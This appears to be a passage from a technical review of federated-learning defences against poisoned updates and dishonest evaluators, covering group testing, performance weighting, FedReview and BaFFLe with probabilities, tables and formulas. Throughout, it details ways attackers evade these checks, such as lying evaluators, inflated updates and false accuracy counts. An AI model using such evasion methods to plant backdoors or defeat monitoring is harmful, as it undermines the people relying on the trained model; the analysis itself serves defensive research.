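At a chance of 0.0004 per group, with ten groups per round, a poisoned group gets three hostile evaluators about once in 250 rounds. Zhao and colleagues call the chance of complete evasion negligible, which is true for one group but not for a whole training run, which may last for hundreds of rounds. An attacker can try in every round, since the scheme keeps no record of whose groups failed earlier tests. When an attempt succeeds, the evaluators will pass even an update that wrecks the model, unless the server clips it.

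### Accusations against clean groups

Falsely accusing a clean group is far easier than protecting a poisoned one, because one hostile evaluator can halve a clean group's weight, while a poisoned group gets its full weight only if all three of its evaluators are hostile. About 30% of clean groups are assigned at least one hostile evaluator. If every hostile evaluator accuses every clean group it receives, the average weight of a clean group falls from 1 to 0.83.

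Adding evaluators makes this worse, because the first report halves a group's weight no matter how many evaluators there are. With ten evaluators instead of three, about 71% of clean groups get at least one hostile evaluator, and the average weight of clean groups drops to 0.62. A rule that ignored a single report out of ten would remove most of this harm, but it would also ignore some true reports.

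However, the attacker has little control over whom it hurts. *PoCQ*, by Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), describes "bad-mouthing", in which evaluators reject valid updates from rivals to damage their reputation. In the 2019 scheme, an evaluator receives only the average of a randomly formed group and is not told who is in it, so a hospital cannot easily single out a competitor, though it can slow training for everyone.

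Honest clients lose much more through contamination, meaning that they share a group with a hostile client. In the same example the chance that a group of ten contains no hostile client is

$$\frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.33$$

so about 67% of the groups are contaminated. For an honest client, the chance that at least one of its nine companions is hostile is about 63%. If the evaluators do their job and report all these groups, the server discards roughly 57 of the 90 honest updates in order to stop ten poisoned ones. False accusations then reduce the weight of the others. Altogether honest updates keep about 31% of the weight they would have had without an attacker, and because the server divides by the number of groups, the global model takes correspondingly shorter steps.

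With 20 hostile clients instead of ten, about 90% of the groups are contaminated, and each clean group has an even chance of being assigned a hostile evaluator.

### Smaller groups

One way to reduce contamination is to put fewer clients in each group. The next table again uses 100 clients, ten of them hostile, and three evaluators per group. It assumes that honest evaluators recognise every contaminated group and that hostile ones always lie.

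| Group size | Contaminated groups | Honest updates in them | Clean groups with a hostile evaluator | Honest weight kept | Downloads for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 63% | 30% | 31% | 30 |
| 5 | 42% | 35% | 29% | 55% | 60 |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 28% | 76% | 150 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 28% | 85% | 300 |

Smaller groups greatly reduce contamination but barely affect false accusation, which depends on the number of evaluators and the share of hostile clients. They also slow the shared backdoor attack. In the first round it would cover about 34% of the distance with groups of five, 18% with pairs and 10% with single updates, assuming the attacker matches its multiplier to the group size.

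An experiment in *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Mazetto and Zarpelão (2026), supports the case for small groups, though it tests a different design. The server trains a separate model for each group and sends all the models to every client. Each client tests them on its own data and continues training from the best one. With motion-sensor data from the phones of 30 volunteers, groups of three withstood attacks better than groups of five. On MNIST, group size hardly mattered. Mazetto and Zarpelão point out that a smaller group is less likely to contain a hostile client, and that people's movements vary more than MNIST's digits. If half the clients are hostile, a random group of three has about a 1 in 8 chance of containing no hostile client, and a group of five has about a 1 in 32 chance.

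Their design also limits the harm a false test result can do. The client uses the result to choose its own starting point and doesn't report any evaluation that could lower another client's weight. A hostile client can deliberately pick the worst model, but this damages only its next update, which it could have poisoned anyway.

One drawback of small groups is extra traffic. A round with 100 clients takes 200 transfers without any tests. Testing every update separately adds 300, which makes the total two and a half times as large.

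The rest of the price is privacy, because an average over fewer clients reveals more about each of them. In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put an upper limit on what one client's update can leak through the sum of $N$ updates. Under their assumptions, which include IID data and a single training step per round, the limit has the form

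$$\frac{a}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1} + \frac{b}{(N-1)B}$$

where $B$ is the number of examples in the training step and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. For large $N$ both terms shrink roughly as $1/N$. Going from groups of ten to groups of five slightly more than doubles the limit, and going to pairs multiplies it by between six and nine. For a single update the formula gives no limit at all. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the leakage was below 5% of the information in a batch of training data, but it increased with the number of rounds.

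### Using more than one grouping

The server could also spare honest clients by keeping past results. The 2019 scheme shuffles the groups every round but uses only the current round's results. An honest client lands in a contaminated group in 63% of rounds, while a client that attacks every round is always in one. If reports were truthful, the chance that an honest client had never been in a group reported clean after ten rounds would be only 1%. If hostile evaluators accused every clean group they received, the chance would be about 5%. The server could therefore tell honest clients from attackers fairly soon, unless the attackers attacked only occasionally.

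*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) lets groups overlap to get several groupings within one round. The server tests each group's average and works out which set of hostile clients best explains the pattern of failures. It runs the tests on its own small dataset, so there are no evaluators to lie, but many servers lack such data. The method also needs some groups to pass. If every group contains a hostile client, all the groups fail and the server flags every client.

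Overlapping groups weaken privacy in a way that separate groups do not. If the server knows the sum of the updates from clients A, B and C and the sum from A, B, C and D, it can subtract the first from the second to get D's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues show that the remaining protection equals that of secure aggregation over $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients whose updates the server can isolate by adding and subtracting group sums.

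*Detect & Score*, by Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), extends the tests over 20 rounds with different groups each time. Detection is measured by the F1 score, which is 1 when the server flags every hostile client and no honest one. On CIFAR-10 with IID data and five hostile clients out of 15, the best single round scored 0.58, and combining all the rounds raised this to 0.96. With non-IID data, combining the rounds raised the score only from 0.44 to 0.50. Repeating the same groups brought no improvement. Xhemrishi et al. warn that a client's model changes little between rounds late in training, so sums from different groupings may again expose it.

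### Reports that nobody can check

Records of past rounds help against poisoned updates, but a server still cannot prove that an evaluator lied. An evaluator that reports a sharp drop in accuracy on the digit 7 may be hostile, or its images of that digit may be unusual. The server would have to inspect those images to tell, and they must stay private. Zhang and colleagues identify this dependence on truthful reports as the weakness their group testing is meant to reduce.

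Abed and colleagues avoid this problem by not testing updates on private data. In PoCQ, which has no central server, an evaluator compares an update's size and direction with those of other updates and publishes the figures behind its vote. Anyone can recompute the size comparison and expose a false vote. With 20 participants, including three, six or nine lying evaluators, PoCQ removed all the liars and no honest participants. But it cannot detect harm that appears only when someone runs the model. Under non-IID data, it rejected none of the poisoned updates from an attack designed to stay within the normal range of honest ones. FLShield, by Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), still tests updates on clients' data and has the server screen the evaluators' results for false ones.

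## Performance weighting: scores as weights when clients have faulty data

If the server can trust its evaluators, it can use detailed scores from them instead of yes-or-no votes. That trust is reasonable when the clients are a few hospitals that may have bad data but don't want to sabotage the model. *Performance Weighting for Robust Federated Learning Against Corrupted Sources* (Stripelis, Abram and Ambite, 2022) presents a scheme for this situation. The other clients test each client's model, and the server uses the resulting score as the model's aggregation weight.

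Ambite, Naveed and colleagues, who worked on brain imaging, say in their project slides, *Efficient Federated Learning in Heterogeneous and Corrupted Environments by Secure Performance Weighting* (2021), that they focus on errors more than on attacks. Their examples include scans with the left and right hemispheres switched and records with the codes for male and female reversed. Such errors corrupt a hospital's test reports as well as its update.

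### From test results to a weight

Each client sets aside 5% of its examples of every class and never trains on them. After local training, the server sends each client's model to the others, one model at a time and without forming groups. Each client that receives a model runs it on its reserved examples and returns a confusion matrix, a table of how many examples with each label the model assigned to each class.

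The server adds up the matrices. Let $M_k[i,j]$ be the total number of examples labelled $i$ that client $k$'s model classified as $j$. The model's accuracy on class $i$ is

$$a_{k,i} = \frac{M_k[i,i]}{\sum_j M_k[i,j]}$$

and its score is the geometric mean of its accuracies on the $C$ classes:

$$s_k = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{C} a_{k,i}\right)^{1/C}$$

A single accuracy of zero would make the whole score zero, so the scheme replaces it with 0.001. The new global model is then

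$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}\,(w_t + \Delta_k)$$

The weights sum to 1, so averaging whole models gives the same result as averaging updates, and the ambiguity in the 2019 equation does not arise. A client's dataset size does not affect its weight.

Adding up the clients' counts helps those that have few examples. In the experiments, ten clients with equal datasets each reserved about 25 images per class. For a model that gets 80% of a class right, an accuracy measured on 25 images has a standard error of eight percentage points. Combining all ten clients' images, about 250 per class, reduces the standard error to 2.5 points.

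The number of tests in this scheme grows with the square of the number of clients, so 50 clients would need 2,450 tests per round, compared with 30 in the 2019 configuration. *Accelerating Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Data and Computational Environments* (Stripelis and Ambite, 2020) reports 11 model transfers per update for an earlier version with ten clients, compared with two for plain averaging. Every client also receives every other client's individual model, which reveals more than a group average. Stripelis and colleagues suggest adding noise or sampling the evaluators, and the 2021 slides describe a plan to run the tests under encryption.

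### Why a geometric mean

For example, suppose client A's model has an accuracy of 0.9 on each of three classes, while client B's has accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, perhaps because B has mislabelled the third class. The table compares four ways to combine the class accuracies. *Towards Competitive Classifiers for Unbalanced Classification Problems* (2016) treats these as members of one family, with the minimum as the extreme case.

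| Combined score | A's score | B's score | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% | 40% |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% | 18% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.90 | 0.03 | 97% | 3% |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.01 | 99% | 1% |

With the arithmetic mean, B's two good classes largely make up for the bad one. The geometric mean multiplies the accuracies, so one very low value pulls down the whole score. B still keeps some weight, which is useful because its data on the other two classes are sound.

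The penalty gets weaker as the number of classes grows, because the formula takes the $C$-th root. Suppose a model never recognises one class and scores 0.9 on all the others. With three classes, it gets about 10% of the weight of a model that scores 0.9 on every class. With ten classes it gets 51%, and with 100 classes 93%.

The 2020 version instead used the micro-F1 score, which Stripelis and Ambite chose because they considered it suitable for unbalanced classes. It is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of correct classifications and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of false positives and false negatives over all classes. But when every image has exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so $FP$ and $FN$ are equal and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy, which can hide a failure on one class.

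### Shuffled and flipped labels

Stripelis and colleagues tested the 2022 scheme on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, each with images from all ten classes. In one set of experiments, each client had 5,000 images, and one, three, five, six or eight clients had faulty labels. In the other, the clients' datasets ranged from 441 to 16,964 images, and the faults affected the one, three or five clients with the most data. The reserved images had the same faults as the training images.

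In the first kind of fault, all of a client's labels were randomly shuffled. When this affected five of ten clients with equally large datasets, geometric weighting came close to the accuracy of training on the five sound clients alone within about 100 rounds, and was far more accurate than plain averaging. When the datasets were unequal and the three largest clients were affected, the accuracy of plain averaging fell to about 0.25, compared with 0.10 for random guessing. Geometric weighting again roughly matched the accuracy of training without the faulty clients.

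However, some of that second advantage probably doesn't come from testing. Plain averaging weights clients by dataset size, so it gave the three faulty clients 72% of the weight. Equal weights would have given them 30%. In 2020, Stripelis and Ambite found that score-based weights beat size-based ones by 9% to 27% when dataset sizes were very unequal, even without faulty data.

In the other, targeted fault, the affected clients labelled all their airplanes as birds. When six of ten equal clients did this, geometric weighting reached the same overall accuracy as training without faulty clients, though it took about 200 rounds instead of 100. But the global model recognised only 30% of airplanes, and only 50% when five clients were affected. It did even worse on airplanes when the score was overall accuracy or the arithmetic mean.

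Keeping faulty clients can still be better than removing them. When datasets were unequal and airplanes were mislabelled at the three largest clients, geometric weighting beat training without those clients. Only 3,586 of their 35,815 images had the wrong label, so excluding these clients would have discarded more than 32,000 correctly labelled images.

### When most of the evaluators are wrong

The scheme helps even when six of the ten evaluators have faulty labels. With shuffled labels, it helps because random errors do not agree with one another. If half the reserved labels are random, a model that is right 80% of the time still matches about 45% of them, while a model trained on random labels matches about 10%.

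With flipped labels, the affected clients' errors agree, but the class accuracies protect the sound clients even when they are the minority. An affected client labels all its airplanes as birds, so every reserved image still labelled "airplane" comes from a sound client. The next table shows the result for six affected clients out of ten, assuming that each model reproduces its own client's labelling 80% of the time and that affected models never predict "airplane" for an image of one.

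| Score | Sound client | Affected client | Combined weight of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.75 | 0.77 | 61% |
| Arithmetic mean of classes | 0.77 | 0.72 | 58% |
| Geometric mean of classes | 0.76 | 0.41 | 45% |

Weighting by overall accuracy slightly favours the faulty models. Only the geometric mean gives the four sound clients most of the weight. With eight affected clients, the same calculation gives the faulty ones 69% of the weight, so the scheme can no longer be expected to preserve accuracy on airplanes. Stripelis and colleagues also found that some affected models classified a few airplanes correctly by chance, which raised their scores well above what the 0.001 would give.

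The protection depends on labels being wrong in only one direction. The reversed sex codes on the 2021 slides cause errors in both directions, so each class contains examples of the other. Suppose a model predicts sex from a scan with 90% accuracy and six of ten hospitals have reversed the codes. In both classes, a model from a hospital with correct codes matches 42% of the pooled labels, and one from a hospital with reversed codes matches 58%. The scheme would raise the six hospitals' combined weight from 60% to 67%, because the labels alone cannot show which coding is correct.

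### How strongly the weight should follow the score

A weight that responds strongly to differences in score also responds to differences that mean nothing. Landau, de Pater and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics*, had six simulated airlines train a model to predict how many more flights an aircraft engine would last. Each airline had data from one engine, and two of them had noisy sensors. The airlines tested one another's models, and the server took the median error $E_k$ for each model. It standardised the values $1/E_k$ by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gave $z_k$, and then set each weight to

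$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The table gives the prediction error on three test engines, in flights (root mean squared error).

| Sensor noise at two airlines | Plain averaging | Weights from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 times the normal variation | 10.2 | 12.9 |
| Equal to the normal variation | 12.3 | 10.1 |

The weighting helped with heavy noise and hurt with light noise. This may be partly because standardising gives any set of scores the same spread. Landau and colleagues illustrate the weighting with two airlines whose errors are 20 and 25, which get weights of 0.80 and 0.20. But with two clients the formula always gives these weights, even if the errors are 20 and 20.01.

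Other methods deliberately limit how much quality scores affect client weights. *Personalized and Adaptive Federated Learning for Canine Cardiomegaly Keypoint Prediction* (2026), on X-ray-style measurements of enlarged dog hearts, combines dataset size with a factor $1 + 0.3q_k$, where $q_k$ is a normalised quality score. If $q_k$ runs from 0 to 1, this factor raises a client's weight by at most 30% before any rescaling. *OCT-FedSIR* (2026), designed for eye clinics with mislabelled images, multiplies the size-based weight by $\exp(-d_k)$ before rescaling. $d_k$ is a suspect model's distance from the nearest model that the system classifies as clean, scaled to at most 1, so the factor never falls below about 0.37. Both rules are safer when the scores are unreliable, but they would do little to reduce the influence of a client whose labels are all random.

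### What a false score can do

Stripelis and colleagues explicitly assume that every client evaluates truthfully. Their scores keep the detail that the yes-or-no reports and stepped penalty of 2019 discard. Zhao and colleagues had considered letting evaluators report the number of correct classifications, but rejected the idea because a hostile client could report an arbitrarily large number for a poisoned model.

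Most of the danger comes from the lack of a limit on the counts. Suppose nine evaluators, each with 25 images per class, test a sound model that gets 180 of the 225 images in each class right. If one evaluator falsely reports 0 out of 25, the measured accuracy falls from 80% to 71%. That is less harmful than in the 2019 scheme, where one false report halves the weight of a group. But if that evaluator reports 0 out of 10,000, the measured accuracy falls to 1.6%. The server could require each client to declare the size of its validation set in advance and reject larger counts, but it would still have to choose a maximum.

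Even with such a limit, the geometric mean makes it easy for a dishonest evaluator to protect a bad model. With ten classes, a model that misses every airplane and gets 80% of everything else right has 51% of a sound model's weight. If one evaluator falsely reports 25 correct airplanes, the model's airplane accuracy rises from zero to 11%, and its weight rises to 82% of a sound model's. With an arithmetic mean, the same false report would raise the model's relative weight only from 90% to 91%.

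A hostile client can also do damage without false reports, because its weight never reaches zero. Suppose it multiplies all its model's parameters by a million, and the model then gives every image the same label. Its geometric score is about 0.002, which gives it a weight of 0.03% next to nine clients that score 0.8, but the inflated parameters still enter the average at about 280 times their normal size. The 2019 penalty can remove such an update completely, and a limit on the length of updates would also stop it.

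*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) assumes that clients train properly but may misreport results to improve their standing. Each client's score therefore comes only from the results that other clients report on a shared test set. When nine clients had label noise ranging from none to complete, weighting by these scores produced a better model than plain averaging. In an experiment with six clients, a single client's reports accounted for between 13% and 31% of another's score, where equal influence would be 20%.

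Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest using a median to limit that influence, as do Landau and colleagues, who warn that a median stops working once more than half the clients have noisy data. In the airplane example, a median of the evaluators' overall accuracies would favor the six faulty clients, whereas the four sound clients would still expose the error through the pooled class counts.

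## FedReview: evaluators rank the updates and the worst are removed

A server that can't trust its evaluators can ask them to rank updates instead of scoring them. In *FedReview* (2024), each evaluator ranks the updates from worst to best and estimates how many are bad. The server combines these reports into one ranking and one estimate, removes that many of the worst updates and averages the rest.

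### From losses to removals

In each round, the server picks some clients to train and then picks evaluators (the paper calls them reviewers) from the rest, so no client tests its own update. Most of the experiments have 100 clients, of which ten train and ten others evaluate. Each evaluator receives all ten updates, adds each one separately to the global model and computes the resulting model's average loss on its own training examples. The loss, which is the error measure that training is meant to reduce, is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

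The evaluator then counts the updates whose loss is unusually high. Let $\mu$ be the median of the losses $\ell_i$. The spread is the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

$$\sigma = \text{median}_i\, |\ell_i - \mu|$$

Update $i$ is an outlier if $\ell_i > \mu + k\sigma$, with $k = 1$ by default. Here is what one evaluator might find for ten updates, of which I and J are poisoned.

| Update | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
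|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| Distance from median | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.42 | 2.12 |

The median is 0.48 and the MAD is 0.045, so the cutoff is 0.525. The evaluator counts three outliers: the two poisoned updates and H, which is honest. If the evaluator used the mean and standard deviation instead, J's loss of 26 would raise the cutoff to about 10.8, and update I would no longer count as an outlier.

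The server estimates the number of bad updates, $n$, as the median of the evaluators' counts. It then gives one vote to each of the $n$ worst updates in every ranking and removes the $n$ updates with the most votes.

Suppose $n = 3$ and two of the ten evaluators are hostile. The eight honest evaluators all rank I and J as the worst, so each gets eight votes. Their third votes scatter because the honest updates are nearly equally good. H gets three, C and F get two each, and E gets one. The two hostile evaluators vote only against honest updates, and both include F, bringing it to four votes. The server removes I, J and F.

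F was removed with only four of ten votes against it, although the paper calls this a majority vote. *FIDELIS* (2025), a blockchain-based scheme in which clients also vote on every update, accepts an update only if more than half of the votes favour it. F would have stayed under that rule. The votes would also determine the number of rejections, so the server would not need to estimate it beforehand.

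### A quarter of the updates, with or without an attack

The cutoff tends to catch honest updates like H because, by definition, half of the losses are farther from the median than the MAD, however close together the losses are. If the losses are spread symmetrically, half of those are on the high side, so with $k = 1$ an evaluator flags a quarter of the updates on average even when nobody is attacking. With ten updates, exactly five are farther from the median than the MAD (barring ties), and on average 2.5 of them are high. If the distribution has a long tail of high losses, the evaluator flags a larger share, such as 31% for an exponential distribution.

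Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, describe a more severe version of the same problem. One variant of their method rejects every model whose loss is above the median, and they object that it treats half the clients as suspicious in every round, whatever their losses. Their alternative clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster, so the server can keep every client if the losses are all close together. Without an attack, it classified between 98% and 100% of clients correctly. However, they also report 92% to 99% for the median variant, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that flags half the clients.

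A simpler remedy is a higher cutoff. Two later methods use the median and MAD in the same way but set the cutoff much farther from the median. The last column of the table assumes that honest clients' scores follow a normal distribution.

| Rule | Cutoff in MADs | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 37% |
| $k = 1$ (the default) | 1 | 25% |
| 2.03 estimated standard deviations | 3.0 | 2% |
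| 3.5 estimated standard deviations | 5.2 | 0.02% |

The third rule comes from Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*. They chose the cutoff by running the system without attackers and finding the value that 2% of the scores exceeded. In their main experiments, the server then rejected 1.65% of honest clients and 95.2% of hostile ones. The server computes these scores with a different test, using ten clean images of its own, but the calibration would work for losses too. It requires runs that are known to be free of attackers, and it may not carry over to another task. When Kim and colleagues used the same settings on a different dataset and network, the average attack success rate rose from 0.53% to 26%.

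The fourth rule comes from *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026). On moderately non-IID data without an attack, their server rejected about 10% of honest updates, far more than 0.02%. A second rule, on the direction and length of updates, caused some of these rejections. But non-IID data also produce more extreme scores than a normal distribution would, so the last column is probably too optimistic for real clients.

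### Results with 20% hostile clients

*FedReview* reports tests on four datasets: Purchase-100 (shopping records), EMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10, and FEMNIST (handwritten characters from 3,597 clients). Twenty percent of the clients were hostile. They multiplied their poisoned updates by five, and when the server picked them as evaluators, they ranked the poisoned updates above the honest ones. The table gives main accuracy after 100 rounds.

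| Dataset | Plain averaging, attacked | Best rival, attacked | Ranking and removal, attacked | Plain averaging, no attack | Ranking and removal, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.35% | 52.14% | 82.98% | 85.45% | 85.70% |
| EMNIST | 2.13% | 62.78% | 78.70% | 81.06% | 80.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.00% | 66.19% | 84.56% | 87.76% | 87.80% |
| FEMNIST | 3.41% | 51.43% | 56.54% | 62.46% | 62.56% |

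The attack reduced plain averaging to roughly random guessing. On Purchase-100, the best rival method was the trimmed mean. On the other three datasets, it was ARFED, which removes outlying updates. None of the rival methods had test data. With a multiplier of three, plain averaging still reached 62% on Purchase-100, so the size of the updates causes much of the damage.

The last two columns suggest that the unnecessary removals do little harm in these experiments. On the randomly divided datasets, the honest updates are similar, and averaging seven or eight of them works nearly as well as averaging ten. *FedReview* attributes its small gains over plain averaging to the removal of low-quality honest updates. This is possible, but the gains are at most 0.25 points, and the method lost 0.61 points on EMNIST.

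The defence is less robust than these results suggest. With 30% hostile clients, accuracy fell to 43% on Purchase-100 and to the level of guessing on EMNIST. Lowering $k$ to 0.5 restored it to 75% and 69%, but flagged more honest updates. With 40% hostile clients, the model was useless at either setting. One reason is that the cutoff only makes sense if the median loss belongs to an honest client. If 40 of 100 clients are hostile and the server draws ten at random, at least half of the ten updates are poisoned in 36% of rounds, compared with 2.5% when 20 clients are hostile. The operator also has to choose $k$ without knowing how many clients are hostile, which the method is supposed to estimate.

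In another test, the attacker knew the details of the defence and tried poisoned updates on simulated evaluators before sending them. The paper reports that the defence substantially limited the damage. But these trials were so slow that the experimenters stopped the attacker's search at a coarser precision than in their other attacks, so an attacker who searched more finely might do somewhat better. The count also depends on poisoned updates raising the loss on ordinary examples, which a backdoor need not do.

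### Evaluators with uneven data

An evaluator whose data is mostly from one class will rank updates mainly by how well they do on that class. For non-IID data, *FedReview* therefore has each evaluator draw its test examples so that all the classes it holds count equally. The next table shows accuracy under the same attack. A lower $\alpha$ means the clients' class mixtures differ more. In the "some classes" setting, each client has only a subset of the classes.

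| Dataset and division | Basic version | Balanced version | Plain averaging, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, $\alpha = 1$ | 49.29% | 49.73% | 51.94% |
| Purchase-100, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 42.40% | 46.94% | 49.93% |
| Purchase-100, some classes | 82.81% | 84.63% | 88.85% |
| EMNIST, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.13% | 72.90% | 74.83% |
| EMNIST, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 2.13% | 60.18% | 72.24% |
| EMNIST, some classes | 70.15% | 72.51% | 76.47% |

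The balanced version is within about two to four points of attack-free averaging in five of the six cases and 12 points below it in the other. Balancing may not be the only reason for these results, because the experimenters also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.015 for this version. Balancing also cannot supply classes that are missing from an evaluator's data. The 2019 scheme picks evaluators by class for this reason, whereas the server in FedReview picks them at random.

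### What a liar can do with a ranking

Ranking limits each evaluator's influence. In the performance-weighting scheme, an evaluator could ruin a sound model's score by reporting zero correct answers out of 10,000. In FedReview, every evaluator has $n$ votes and can give each update only one, so two liars can add at most two votes to any update. False outlier counts also have little effect. If the eight honest evaluators report 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 outliers, the median is 3 whether the two liars both report 0 or both report 10, while the mean would move from 2.3 to 4.3.

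*FRL* (2021) applies the same principle to training. Clients send a ranking of the model's parameters instead of numerical changes, and the server combines the rankings by voting. Using rankings leaves a hostile client far fewer possible submissions.

Rankings, like the yes-or-no reports of 2019, also avoid the problem that raw scores from different clients are not comparable. *FedReview* reports that the server removed all the poisoned updates in most cases when fewer than half the evaluators were hostile. With 20 hostile clients among 100, a group of ten evaluators rarely has a hostile majority.

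Lying evaluators can still influence which updates are removed when the server removes more updates than were poisoned. In the example, honest evaluators ensured that I and J were removed, and the liars decided the third removal. Their votes would have changed nothing if the server had estimated $n = 2$. If no poisoned updates had arrived and $n$ had still been 2 or 3, they could have influenced every removal. Because the liars see individual updates, rather than group averages as in the 2019 scheme, they can also target a specific one for removal, such as the only update that improves the model on a rare class.

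### Full weight or none

A ranking doesn't show how much the updates differ. In the example, H's loss is 0.03 above G's and I's is 1.37 above H's, but H and I each rank just one place below the previous update. The server then either keeps an update at full weight or drops it, so it drops an honest update that falls just past the cutoff and gives full weight to a poisoned one that falls just short of it.

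Shrestha and Joshi compared rejection with softer weights on MNIST. Their server tested each update on 1,000 of its own images and turned the score into a weight between about 0.0025 and 0.9975 before rescaling. A fifth of the clients were hostile and labelled every digit as the next one up. On moderately uneven data, weighting alone and weighting with rejection both reached about 98.4% accuracy. On very uneven data, weighting alone reached 96.5% and weighting with rejection reached 95.3%. The version with rejection removed 23% of the honest updates and still let through 11% of the poisoned ones. It also used a trimmed mean, so rejection may not explain the whole difference.

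However, these hostile clients did not inflate their updates. As with performance weighting, a small weight may not be enough to offset an inflated update.

In experiments by Landau and colleagues with airlines' engine models, whether it was better to keep only the best model or to use graded weights depended on how noisy the data were. When the server kept only the model with the best test score in each round, the prediction error on clean data was 11.6 flights, compared with 10.1 for graded weights. With heavy noise at two airlines, keeping only the best model did better, with an error of 9.5 flights compared with 10.1.

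### Every evaluator downloads every update

When ten evaluators each download ten updates, the tests take 100 transfers, on top of the 20 in an ordinary round with ten training clients. The CIFAR-10 experiments used ResNet-18, whose standard PyTorch version has 11.7 million parameters and takes up 44.7 MB. The tests therefore add about 4.5 GB to a round that would otherwise transfer 0.9 GB, and each evaluator downloads 447 MB. On FEMNIST, with 30 training clients and 30 evaluators, the tests take 900 transfers and the rest of the round takes 60.

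The paper calls this overhead the method's main drawback and suggests training for fewer rounds, because 40 rounds were enough to beat the competing methods in most experiments. But 40 rounds with tests take 4,800 transfers, compared with 2,000 for 100 rounds of plain averaging.

Evaluation also takes considerable computing time. Each evaluator runs ten models over its whole training set, while a training client makes five passes over its data. If a training pass takes about three times as much computation as a test pass, an evaluator does about two thirds as much computation as a training client.

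FedReview also puts clients' privacy at risk. With 20 hostile clients among 100, at least one of the ten evaluators is hostile in about 90% of rounds. That evaluator receives every honest client's individual update, from which it can sometimes reconstruct training data. The server can't prevent this with secure aggregation, because the evaluators need the separate updates to rank them.

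## BaFFLe: clients vote on the combined model

In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), clients test only the new global model, after the server has combined their updates. Neither the server nor the evaluators need to see an individual update, so secure aggregation becomes possible again. The name stands for "backdoor detection via feedback-based federated learning", and the paper appeared at an IEEE conference on distributed computing in 2021.

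### The feedback loop

In each round, the server combines the updates into a candidate for the new global model. It sends the candidate to randomly chosen evaluators, together with the most recent accepted models. Each evaluator tests the models on its own data and votes to accept or reject the candidate. If at least $q$ evaluators vote to reject it, the server discards the candidate and keeps the old global model.

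For each class, an evaluator measures the share of images in that class that a model gets wrong and the share of images assigned to the class that belong elsewhere. With ten classes, that makes 20 error rates per model. The evaluator then calculates how these rates change from each model to the next. A window of $\ell = 20$ means 21 accepted models, which give 20 past changes, and the step from the latest accepted model to the candidate gives one more.

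To decide whether the latest change is unusual, the evaluator uses the local outlier factor, a standard statistic that compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Treat each list of 20 changes as a point $x$, and let $\lambda(x)$ be the density around it, roughly one divided by the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Then

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \,\in\, \text{nearest } k} \frac{\lambda(o)}{\lambda(x)}$$

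A value near 1 means the point is about as isolated as its neighbours. If past changes typically lie a distance of 1 apart and the new one lies 6 away from the nearest of them, its factor is about 6. The evaluator sets its cutoff from the behaviour of recently accepted models. A fixed cutoff would work badly because changes shrink as training settles, so a jump that is normal early on would be suspicious later.

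The method needs a fairly stable model and a mostly clean history. In the experiments on early poisoning, Andreina and colleagues let the attacker plant backdoors at rounds 100 and 300, then switched the test on at round 530. On CIFAR-10, the backdoors disappeared almost immediately because the model was still changing so fast. There were 12 later attacks on each dataset, and the evaluators missed only one, on FEMNIST.

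### How many objections it takes

Suppose that $t$ of the $m$ evaluators are hostile. The quorum $q$ must be larger than $t$, or the hostile evaluators could reject clean models by themselves. It must also be at most $m - t$, so that the honest evaluators can reject a poisoned model even if no hostile evaluator votes to reject it. With ten evaluators, of which three are hostile, $q$ can be anything from 4 to 7.

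Honest evaluators also make mistakes. If a share $\rho$ of them miss a poisoned model, only $(1-\rho)(m-t)$ honest objections remain, and these must still outnumber the liars:

$$(1-\rho)(m-t) > t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t < \frac{(1-\rho)\,m}{2-\rho}$$

Andreina and colleagues found that up to about half the evaluators were wrong in the attacks that were hardest to detect. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $m = 10$, the limit on hostile evaluators is 3.33, so the system tolerates three of the ten.

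This leaves little margin. With three liars, $q$ must be at least 4, so four of the seven honest evaluators must notice the attack. If about half of them notice, that could easily mean only three. The formula also ignores false alarms. If each honest evaluator independently objects to 5% of clean models, the three liars always object, and $q = 4$, then a single false alarm is enough to reject a clean model. This happens in 30% of clean rounds. Raising $q$ to 5 reduces this to 4%, but then five of the seven honest evaluators must notice a real attack.

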